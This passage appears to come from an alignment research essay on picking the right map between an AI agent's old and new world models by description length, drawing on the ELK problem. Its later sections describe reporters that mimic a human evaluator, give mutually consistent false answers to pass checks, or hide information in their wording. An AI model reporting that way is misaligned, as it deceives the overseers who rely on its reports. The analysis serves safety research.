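| Bits | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total | Final map, all pairs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
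| A | 300 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 430 | 40 | 390 |
| B | 200 | 120 | 80 | 50 | 450 | 200 | 250 |

A has the lower total, but B has the lower regret. The total matches the two-part criterion. Since L_preq = R + L_final, the regret takes the place of L(φ), and the code length under the final map takes the place of the corrections. Choosing by regret alone would leave out the corrections. It would even favour a learner that never improves on the uniform code, because that learner has zero regret although Alice needs 1,200 bits to send the 400 old states.

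If the old states are the eight cells of the corridor, B's starting weights must already contain useful information, because 2.0 bits per pair is less than the 3 bits a uniform code takes. With a uniform code for the first block, B's total would be 550 bits and its regret 350.

A large model can have the opposite problem, overfitting the first few blocks and then needing many more to make up for the extra bits. In one of Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers, the bits per label fell below the uniform code's after 1,000 images, but the running total did so only after 5,000. They address this by switching between models during the message. In the example, using B for the first block and A for the rest takes 330 bits, plus a few to encode the switch. This is a better code for the data, but its length no longer measures how well either candidate does on its own.

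### Probes on real and random tags

Voita and Titov's probe on layer 0 of ELMo was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags had the longer code. The probe needs many examples to memorise a tag for each word, and its poor predictions until then lengthen the prequential code.

Voita and Titov got the same result with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten designs. The prequential code was longer for the random tags in all ten, at 275 to 438 kilobits compared with 163 to 173 for the real tags. The variational probes, which drop unneeded units, kept 33 and 49 units in their two hidden layers for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

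Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. The table gives code lengths in kilobits for tagging parts of speech, labelling phrase types, and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference).

| Task and layer | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Variational, trained | Variational, random | Prequential, trained | Prequential, random |
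|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, layer 1 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 209 | 273 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types, layer 1 | 86.4% | 77.6% | 603 | 877 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Coreference, layer 1 | 92.9% | 90.7% | 50.3 | 54.5 | 51 | 65 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2% | 90.4% | 56.8 | 54.3 | 55 | 65 |

Voita and Titov conclude that the two codes agree, but the last row is an exception. The variational code is shorter for the random network, and the prequential code is shorter for the trained one. The codes also disagree about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for recognising names (27 against 30 kilobits under the variational code, 27 against 26 under the prequential code). So two reasonable codes can give opposite rankings when the gap is 5% or 10%, and two bridges that both fit well could easily be that close.

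### What the regret bounds

A difference between two code lengths is not automatically a code length for anything. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, face this problem in estimating *epiplexity*, their measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

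|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever looks random to such an observer. This is a two-part code restricted to models that run fast enough. A conditional version for labels given inputs would apply to bridges, with old states as the labels.

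Finzi and colleagues cannot search all programs, so one of their estimates is the regret of a neural network. They give two reasons why it is not a rigorous bound. First, the complexity of the final map is roughly the complexity of the pairs and map together minus the complexity of the pairs given the map. L_preq and L_final are only upper bounds on these, and the difference of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. If the corrections under B's map contain a pattern that would shorten them from 200 bits to 50, using it raises B's estimate from 250 to 400 bits, moving it above A's. Second, even if both bounds were exact, it would follow only that some program of that length produces the map, and this program might be too slow to meet the time limit.

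Yang and colleagues prove a different kind of bound. Keep the new states fixed, let the old states vary as chance allows, and train the map on each version. This gives a distribution T over trained weights θ. Under one condition,

average regret ≥ H_T(θ | new states) − H_T(θ | new states, old states)

H_T is the entropy under T. The first term is the average number of bits needed to identify the trained weights, given the new states and the training procedure. The second term is the part from random choices during training, which Alice would recover by bits-back coding. The description length in this theorem is therefore measured with a code that gives short codewords to weights that training often produces, not by the length of a formula or program.

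The condition requires the final map to give the recorded old states at least as much probability as T gives them once the trained weights are known. It typically holds when the map fits almost perfectly and many different sets of old states would have led to the same weights. It fails when the map underfits, or when it memorises so much that the weights almost identify the old states. Yang and colleagues say nobody can check the condition directly for a deep network.

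The theorem is of little use for a bridge when each new state determines the old one, as in the corridor. The weights then carry no information about the old states beyond what the new states give, so the right-hand side is zero however complicated the map is. The bound becomes informative only if T also covers other old models that the agent might have had.

Yang and colleagues tested their theory indirectly, by checking whether regret predicts the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. They trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 99 on the full training set of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. The corresponding correlations for an estimate of how much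 information the weights hold about the training set were only 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the correlations between regret and the gap also exceeded 0.9. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot bound any description length. All three had underfitted badly, with training accuracy below 25%.

Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. The gap in loss is the loss on new images minus the loss on training images. The regret per image is the average loss on blocks that the network had not yet trained on, minus the same training loss. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that regret measures the length of any description. Yang and colleagues' guarantee for new data is also loose, because at 95% confidence it multiplies the average regret by 40. A's average regret of 390 bits would become 15,600 bits, or 39 for each of the 400 pairs, which is far too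 many for a useful guarantee.

### A price for one map

A prequential total is the code length for a learning procedure applied to a family of maps. Changing the starting weights, the optimiser or the stopping rule can change the total even if the family stays the same. Blier and Ollivier trained one image-network design with and without two common training aids (altered copies of the images and a method that rescales activations) and got different code lengths. A designer comparing the position map with the report map needs a code length for each map, but the prequential total measures the affine learner that could produce either.

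Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate the code length of individual solutions by changing the training data. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more, and the images contained up to three kinds of clue: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. To isolate the solution that uses only colour, they shuffled everything else, trained networks on growing amounts of this data, and measured the regret. They then measured how many bits per label the same solution needed on the original images. A solution with regret R that needs c bits per label has a total length of R + cN on N images.

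This formula predicts that a network's preferred solution changes as data accumulate. If the regrets of the two candidates in the table stay fixed, the totals are 390 + 0.1N for A and 250 + 0.5N for B, so B has the shorter code below 350 pairs and A does above 350.

Marty and colleagues found such changes in small networks with two hidden layers. When colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and shape always did, the networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many. In another set-up, shape was right only 85% of the time. A watermark and colour together gave the exact label, but using them meant memorising 100 watermark patterns. These networks used shape at intermediate amounts of data and the watermark with more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which the networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976.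 The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidates uses a separate feature.

The second set-up suggests that collecting more pairs can favor the wrong bridge. If an unintended map predicts the recorded old states slightly better than the intended one, then with enough pairs it will have the shorter total code length, despite its greater complexity.

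In the corridor, the same method measures the position map's code length by shuffling the camera bits, and the report map's by shuffling the position bits. The affine learner must now determine all six weights and the constant, so each map has seven outputs that the learner can't predict, at 3 bits each, for a total of 21 bits. The mirror map also takes 21 bits if the designer generates its outputs as targets. The method therefore gives each map its own code length, but the lengths are equal. The designer must also know which parts of the new state to shuffle, which is hard in a neural world model.

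*Requential Coding* (2026) offers another way to price a single trained model, and Finzi and colleagues use it as their more rigorous estimate. Alice trains a second model, the teacher, on the real data. At each step the teacher generates an artificial example, Alice sends it to Bob, and both train the same student on it. Bob never needs the teacher. The student's current predictions help to encode the example, so in bits it takes about

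D + log₂(1 + D) + 4

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's. If the student already agrees with the teacher, D is zero, however random the examples are. The sum over all steps is the length of a code for the final student alone, and Alice can add the corrections for the real old states as in any two-part code.

The teacher can be any model, so a designer could use the position map, the report map and the mirror map as teachers in turn. The overhead would be a problem for maps this short. When the teacher is certain of a cell and the student gives all eight the same probability, D is 3 bits but the message takes about 9. For large networks, sending a big batch of examples in each message avoids most of this overhead. *Requential Coding* reports 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, while Finzi and colleagues report a slowdown of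 2 to 10 times. On their data sets, the prequential estimate was typically several times the requential one. The two estimates correlated well, especially among similar data sets, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

### Easy to learn and short to write

Marty and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity in this approach means ease of learning, and that a learner's built-in knowledge affects the result. Kolmogorov complexity differs from ease of learning because a short program can compute a map that no practical learner discovers.

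The clearest case is a pseudo-random generator whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, this output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, although the program and its seed are short. If the new world model stored the old states in a form scrambled by such a generator, a short program could unscramble them. But the prequential learner would never improve on the uniform code, so its total code length would be the same as for random data and its regret would be close to zero.

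Finzi and colleagues also tested maps from one state to another, in an experiment unusually close to the bridge problem. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one.

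| Rule | Bits to name the rule | Progress in training | Estimated epiplexity | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | fast, then complete | low | low |
| 30 | 8 | none | low | high |
| 54 | 8 | slow and continuing | high | medium |

Written as programs, the three maps have almost the same length, because they differ only in the 8-bit rule. A designer who compared regrets would find rule 30 about as simple as rule 15, since the learner learns almost nothing from rule 30. The total code length correctly separates what the learner can predict from what it can't, but by that measure rule 30 would still be far more complex than rule 15.

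Prequential length also depends on the direction of the map. A short program for an invertible map gives a short program for its inverse, because the second program can try all inputs until one fits, but this search may take far too long for a learner. When Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only eight steps, their model learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but it fell short of the best possible prediction in the reverse direction. De Blanc's scheme needs a map in both directions, and the two maps could have similar Kolmogorov complexities but very different prequential lengths.

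A map can also be easy to learn and long to write. Take two world models with 4,096 activations each, 16 bits per activation, and an affine learner that fits by least squares. Ignoring rounding errors, it needs 4,097 sufficiently varied pairs to determine the map, whether that map is the identity, a reordering of the units or an arbitrary rotation. If Alice sends those old states without compression, the total is

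4,097 × 4,096 × 16 = 268,500,992 bits

which is exactly what it would take to send every weight of an affine map at 16 bits each. A reordering needs only about 43,250 bits, but this learner doesn't look for reorderings. If training started from the identity map instead, the identity would take no bits at all.

This agrees with a classical result that Blier and Ollivier cite. Under strong assumptions about the data and the model, the prequential code has the same length as the two-part and Bayesian codes up to a constant, with a penalty per parameter of half the logarithm of the number of samples. Deep networks usually break these assumptions, and Blier and Ollivier suggest that this partly explains why the prequential code could do so much better on their image data. An affine stitching layer comes much closer to meeting the assumptions. The prequential penalty then depends mostly on the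 number of parameters in the family and is nearly the same for simple and complicated maps within it.

### One number for maps that agree

The map affects the code only through its predictions for the recorded pairs. While the camera is right, the position map, the report map and every blend of the two make the same predictions, so the affine learner's 12 bits apply to all of them. Bob still gets only one of these maps, because training produces a single set of weights.

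Least squares gives the even blend, which outputs 3.5 when the agent is in cell 0 and the camera reads 7. If the new model stored each camera bit as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the smallest weights that fit would rely almost entirely on the camera, because a small weight is enough when the activation is large. The output for the same state would then be 6.9, but the prequential total would still be 12 bits.

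Three varied pairs recorded while the camera is wrong are enough to break the tie, because they fix the three remaining weights. They raise the total by 9 bits to 21. But the total is the same whether these pairs lead Bob to the position map or to the report map because the old model relies on the same camera.

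## Telling apart the ways in which a proxy picks the wrong map

When a designer ends up with the wrong map, the type of error determines whether more computing time, a better code or different data would help. In a *search error*, the optimiser misses a map that has a shorter code under the proxy than the one it chose. In a *code error*, the proxy ranks two maps differently from the ideal description length, which is K(φ) bits for the map plus the bits for its corrections. In a *criterion error*, the ideal description length is shorter for an unintended map than for the intended one.

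### A test with a known map

To tell these errors apart, the designer needs a test case where the intended map is known. The designer runs the search as usual, then computes the intended map's code length under the same proxy and on the same pairs. If the intended map has a shorter code than the map the search returned, the search failed. This happened on the parity task, where training missed the much shorter hand-built solution. If the intended map has a longer code, even a perfect optimiser would not have returned it, so the problem is in the code or the criterion.

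The comparison is fair only if the intended map gets the best code that the proxy allows. For a variational code, this means fitting the precision of each weight around the intended values. For a prequential code, the designer would need something like requential coding, with the intended map as the teacher. A search error can also hide another error, because a better optimiser may find a wrong map with an even shorter code, so the designer should repeat the test after improving the search.

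Separating code errors from criterion errors is harder. Suppose the search returns a wrong map that takes 100 bits to describe and needs another 400 bits of corrections, while the intended map needs no corrections. The table uses invented figures.

| Intended map under the proxy | Shortest program anyone finds for it | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 450 bits | not needed | search error |
| 700 bits | 300 bits | code error |
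| 700 bits | 450 bits | evidence of a code error, but no proof |
| 700 bits | 700 bits | code or criterion error, undecided |

A 300-bit program for the right map shows that it has a shorter total description than the wrong map, up to a machine-dependent constant, because the wrong map's corrections alone take 400 bits. A 450-bit program doesn't show this, because the wrong map itself might have a description as short as 20 bits, which would bring its total to only 420.

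If nobody finds a shorter program for the intended map, the designer can compare the two maps under several unrelated codes. A criterion error becomes more likely if the wrong map has the shorter description under all of them, since different codes miss different regularities. But they may all miss the same one, such as the seed behind a set of pseudo-random weights. To prove a criterion error, the designer needs a lower bound on the intended map's complexity, and no program can compute such bounds in general.

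The designer can get around this by picking the intended map at random from all 4,096! orders of a layer's units. Fewer than one order in a million has a complexity more than 20 bits below log₂(4096!), which is about 43,250. If the search then returns a wrong map with a total of 40,000 bits, that map almost certainly has a shorter ideal description length than the intended one. The randomness has to come from a physical source, because a pseudorandom generator's seed would give the order a short description, and an apparent criterion error could then be a code error.

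The remedy for a search error is a better optimiser or starting point. For a code error, such as the reversed ranking under the 10% compressor, it is a code that can express the regularity the original code missed. Neither remedy helps with a criterion error, because a better optimiser or code makes the designer more likely to get the wrong map.

### Where known maps come from

The easiest test cases are a copy of the old network with one layer's units shuffled, where the right bridge undoes the shuffle, and a network stitched to itself, where the right bridge is the identity map. The stitches that Balogh and Jelasity trained on task loss moved away from the identity map because the identity map had a higher task loss, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

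In these cases both networks represent the same things in the same way, so they don't test a change of ontology. Networks compiled from programs, like the hand-built parity solution, could test one. A designer could write two programs for the corridor, one that stores the position as a number and one that stores the six bits, and compile both. The designer would know which activations hold which variable, and therefore the exact map between the two networks. The designer could also easily include a rival, such as the report map, and compute the code lengths of both maps.

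The drawback is that compiled weights are unusually tidy. For example, a mixture prior with narrow peaks suits weights that take only a few distinct values, but may do much worse on trained weights. Training the compiled network further would make its weights more realistic, but someone would then have to check that the variables were still where the compiler put them.

Fine-tuned language models are a less exact but more natural case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduces 12 datasets and a set of models that make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appears in the prompt. The experimenters know both the correct answer and the answer the model has learned to give, so they can tell which one a probe recovers. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong.

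The keyword works much like a broken camera in the corridor. A designer could train one probe to read the correct answer and another to read the model's output, then check whether the shorter probe generalises correctly. The result would still concern answers to single questions, while a bridge has to translate whole states. The error also comes from deliberate fine-tuning, and the network may separate it from the truth more clearly than an ordinary network would.

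### A tie that no code can break

Suppose the search in the corridor returns the report map, although the designer knows that the position map is the intended one. Both maps fit every pair and their formulas are equally long, so the search has not missed a shorter map. Changing the code does not help, because the other codes leave the tie in place and a language model breaks it only through the labels in its context.

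In this case, we can show that the criterion is at fault. Any program for the position map becomes a program for the report map if it first swaps the b bits and the c bits, and the same swap works in the other direction. The two maps' Kolmogorov complexities therefore differ by at most the length of a short instruction. Changing the reference machine can produce a difference of that size, so the ideal description length gives no meaningful reason to choose one map over the other. Without the symmetry, proving this would require a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

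Friedl and colleagues describe the same difficulty for training in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If the wind gauge jams at zero, an AI that learned to report the weather will work out the wind from other evidence, while one that learned to report the gauge reading will answer that there is no wind.

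Two proven results concern an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn their pattern, then every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's judgements.

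The result about a flawless evaluator applies only to training that is indifferent between equally capable agents. A preference for short maps is not indifferent, so the theorem leaves open whether simplicity could select the right map. The corridor's symmetry rules this out in one case. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so they do not address the problem of mapping one ontology to another.

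Neural world models are unlikely to be this symmetrical. The intended map and its rival will usually differ in description length, and preferring the shorter one helps only if it is the intended map.

### When the wrong reporter is the shorter one

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator when both give the same answers in training. They suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends on certain others. The direct translator contains a function for each human variable. To find the diamond, for example, it might search the predictor's variables for every point in space. The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the planned actions, and runs inference on them in the human's net.

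A penalty on complexity can favour the simulator over the direct translator when the predictor's model is far from the human's. The translator needs only definitions of the human's concepts in the predictor's terms, but its length grows with the distance between the two models. The simulator needs the entire human model and a procedure for reasoning with it, so its length depends almost entirely on the human model. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human who thinks in terms of solid objects and a predictor that works with molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each additional layer may lengthen the translation, until the simulator becomes the shorter reporter. Restricting the reporter to a single kind of question only delays this.

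For a bridge, the old world model takes the place of the human, and the simulator becomes the map that recovers the observation and runs the old model on it. This map's description hardly grows as the new model's concepts become more alien. If Bob still has the old model, Alice doesn't need to describe it, and the map takes little more than an instruction to run it. A better code would give this short description more reliably, so improving the code could make the proxy more likely to pick the simulator.

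Readers of the proposal raised three objections to the counterexample. If the people who label the training data have AI assistants, the simulator has to reproduce what these better-informed people would conclude, so its length also grows with the available computation. The translator can use results the predictor has already computed, which may shorten its description as well as its running time. The translator's length may also have an upper limit, roughly the complexity of the predictor plus a term that depends on the human model. These objections weaken the counterexample, but none of them shows that the translator is shorter.

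The designer needs the translator to be shorter than all its rivals, not just the human simulator. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could learn to reason for itself in other ways and still answer every training question correctly.

### Limits on time and on what the map may read

A penalty on computation time gives the direct translator a different advantage. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Lookup also takes time if the predictor has, for example, 10¹³ variables. But neither reporter can reason perfectly, and more accurate answers require more work. A larger predictor does more of that work before the translator begins, so the translator's advantage may grow with the predictor's size.

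The translator's advantage disappears if modest effort is enough to answer all the training questions, because the simulator then gains nothing from further reasoning and its running time stops growing. Very hard questions may not help either, because some, such as decoding an encrypted message, would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues still consider this case much more hopeful than their other counterexamples, since a cleverly chosen data set might give the translator a lasting advantage. In the corridor, the position map and the report map each read three bits and perform the same arithmetic, so a time limit cannot separate them.

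Another penalty applies to reporters that read variables the predictor computes late. It penalizes the simulator, which needs the predicted video, because the predictor computes the video last. This could break the tie in the corridor. If the new model computes the agent's position before the camera's report, the position map reads earlier variables than the report map. Neither the recorded pairs nor the lengths of the formulas contain this order of computation.

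Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this penalty too. A robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering works, a reporter can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but computing whether it is really safe takes longer. Similarly, if someone freezes the corridor camera on 7, the new model can predict every later report immediately, but it has to track the agent step by step to compute the agent's position.

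Comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs could expose some false reports. For example, a person might notice that the reporter mentions visible tampering but omits invisible tampering in an almost identical situation. But a reporter can learn to pass such checks by giving false answers that are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent set of false answers always exists, though they are less sure that it is always easy to find.

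### Counting the new model as well

Another idea is to measure the reporter and the predictor together. A translator shows how the predictor's variables relate to human concepts, so it should also make the predictor easier to describe. A simulator helps little with this, because it only uses the location of the video within the predictor. The invented figures below, in millions of bits, show how the comparison could work.

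| Predictor and reporter | Predictor alone | Reporter alone | Bits saved by sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, direct translator | 100 | 8 | 7 | 101 |
| Complex, human simulator | 100 | 6 | 0 | 106 |
| Simple, direct translator | 1 | 8 | at most 1 | at least 8 |
| Simple, human simulator | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

The translator is longer by itself, but it has the shorter total only when the predictor is complex, because a simple predictor leaves too little description length to save. A predictor with a short description can still be enormous when run, like a physics simulation that applies a few laws to a vast number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues note that a realistic simulation would also have to specify which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, which takes many bits.

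In the corridor, the idea can favour the position map because the new model also predicts what happens while the camera is wrong. In those states, the b bits still follow the old model's rules for how a position changes, whereas the c bits stay the same if the camera has frozen. The old model's rules therefore describe the b bits in all 64 states and the c bits in only some of them, so the position map saves more bits in the description of the new model. The idea works only if the new model predicts accurately what happens when the camera is faulty. It also fails if the false report follows the corridor's rules, as a simulated walk that responded to the agent's commands would.

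Christiano and colleagues turn a related idea into a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A wrong reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising the actual predictor and giving nonsensical answers with any other. A later reply describes a simpler way to avoid it, in which the reporter checks only the predictor's size.

The same reply suggests a stricter score for reporters and predictors written as circuits of logic gates. The score is the reporter's size minus the size of the smallest predictor with which it still answers the training questions correctly, and the lowest score wins. Suppose the full predictor has 100 million gates, of which 6 million model people. A simulator with 10 million gates needs only the part that models people, so its score is 10 − 6 = 4. A translator with 102 million gates needs the whole predictor, so its score is 102 − 100 = 2, and it wins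 despite being ten times as large. The simulator can't improve its score by checking individual gates of the predictor, because each check adds one gate to the simulator and one to the smallest predictor it works with. But a translator with 110 million gates would score 10 and lose, and nobody has ruled out an efficient check that detects the whole predictor.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original problem, held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. One group of entries rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second model reconstruct the predictor's activations, which directly uses the reporter to compress the predictor's state. The organisers' counterexample was a reporter that helps the second model without being truthful, by hiding information in its wording or in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about the far side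 of the Moon.

### When two summaries must carry the same information

Most of these counterexamples assume that the right translation between two models can be very long. A theorem by John Wentworth and David Lorell gives conditions under which the translation must be short. It applies to two agents that compress the same data and assumes nothing about how their models work internally.

The data are strings x₁ to xₙ, such as recordings of the same object by different instruments. An agent describes them with a summary and a separate remainder for each string, so that the summary and one remainder are enough to reproduce the corresponding string. The theorem uses two properties:

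- A summary S *mediates* between the strings if S and all the remainders together are within ε bits of the shortest possible description of this form.
- A summary R is *redundant* if, for each string taken alone, R and a remainder are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that string.

If S mediates and R is redundant, then

K(R | S) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x₁, …, xₙ))

so a short program can compute R from S. The reason is fairly simple. S has to contain everything that two or more strings share, because otherwise the description would include it more than once. R can contain only what every string shares, because anything else would waste bits on some of the strings. So S contains all the information in R.

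For example, if ten strings each consist of the same 10,000 random bits followed by 500 random bits of their own, the shortest description of all ten together takes about 15,000 bits, and the shortest description of any one takes about 10,500.

| Summary | All ten strings | String 2 alone | Mediates | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105,000 | 10,500 | no | yes |
| The shared bits | 15,000 | 10,500 | yes | yes |
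| The shared bits and string 1's own bits | 15,000 | 11,000 | yes | no |

If each agent has a summary with both properties, a short program converts either summary into the other. For example, if one agent stores the 10,000 shared bits in reverse order, the program only has to reverse them. A bridge should therefore preserve a concept based on what many observations have in common when the world model changes, provided that the old and new models each have a summary with both properties, over the same strings.

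This could even separate the position from the camera's report. Suppose five instruments record the agent's position during 1,000 "step" commands. The path takes about 1,000 bits to describe, one for each step, and each instrument's own independent faults take another 200 bits. The path is a summary with both properties because it contains what all five logs share. The camera's log is not redundant. Using it to describe the wheel counter's log takes at least 1,400 bits when 1,200 would be enough, because the camera's faults have nothing to do with the wheels.

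### What it would take to check the conditions

The two properties differ in how hard they are to verify. A short program that recovers R from each string alone is enough to show that R is redundant, up to logarithmic terms, if R is in its shortest form. Such a program gives an upper bound on a complexity, and anyone can check the bound by running the program.

To show that S mediates, a designer would need a lower bound on description length that rules out any shorter description of all the strings. A compressor can only refute the claim, by finding a pattern that two strings still share once S is given. A designer could also train a network to predict one string from S, then test whether adding a second string as input improves the prediction. An improvement shows that the two strings share information that S lacks. If there is no improvement, S may mediate, or the network may have failed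 to find the pattern.

The designer can also test the conclusion directly by searching for a short program that turns the new model's summary into the old model's. Finding one proves that the translation is short, whether or not the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem is mainly useful for showing when the search is worthwhile, and it gives no estimate of how long the search will take.

The conditions also fail for most data. If strings 1 and 2 share one fact and strings 2 and 3 share another, a mediating summary must include both facts, so it can't be redundant. The bound contains unspecified constants, and the proof has an overhead of order n log₂ n for telling the strings apart. For 1,000 strings that is about 10,000 bits, which is negligible for long recordings but more than three times the 3,000 bits needed to write down all the old states in the corridor's record. The theorem relates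 two summaries of the same data, so a program that converts one into the other isn't guaranteed to translate states the agent hasn't met yet.

If the instruments always agree, the path and the camera's log contain the same information, and the theorem treats them as equivalent. The instruments must therefore sometimes disagree, and their faults must be independent. If an agent interferes with all five in the same way, the information they share includes the false position. Christiano and colleagues similarly object that additional sensors may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system. To separate the position map from the report map despite such interference, the designer would need some pairs in which every instrument is wrong but the old state is correct, for example because a person went into the corridor and looked.
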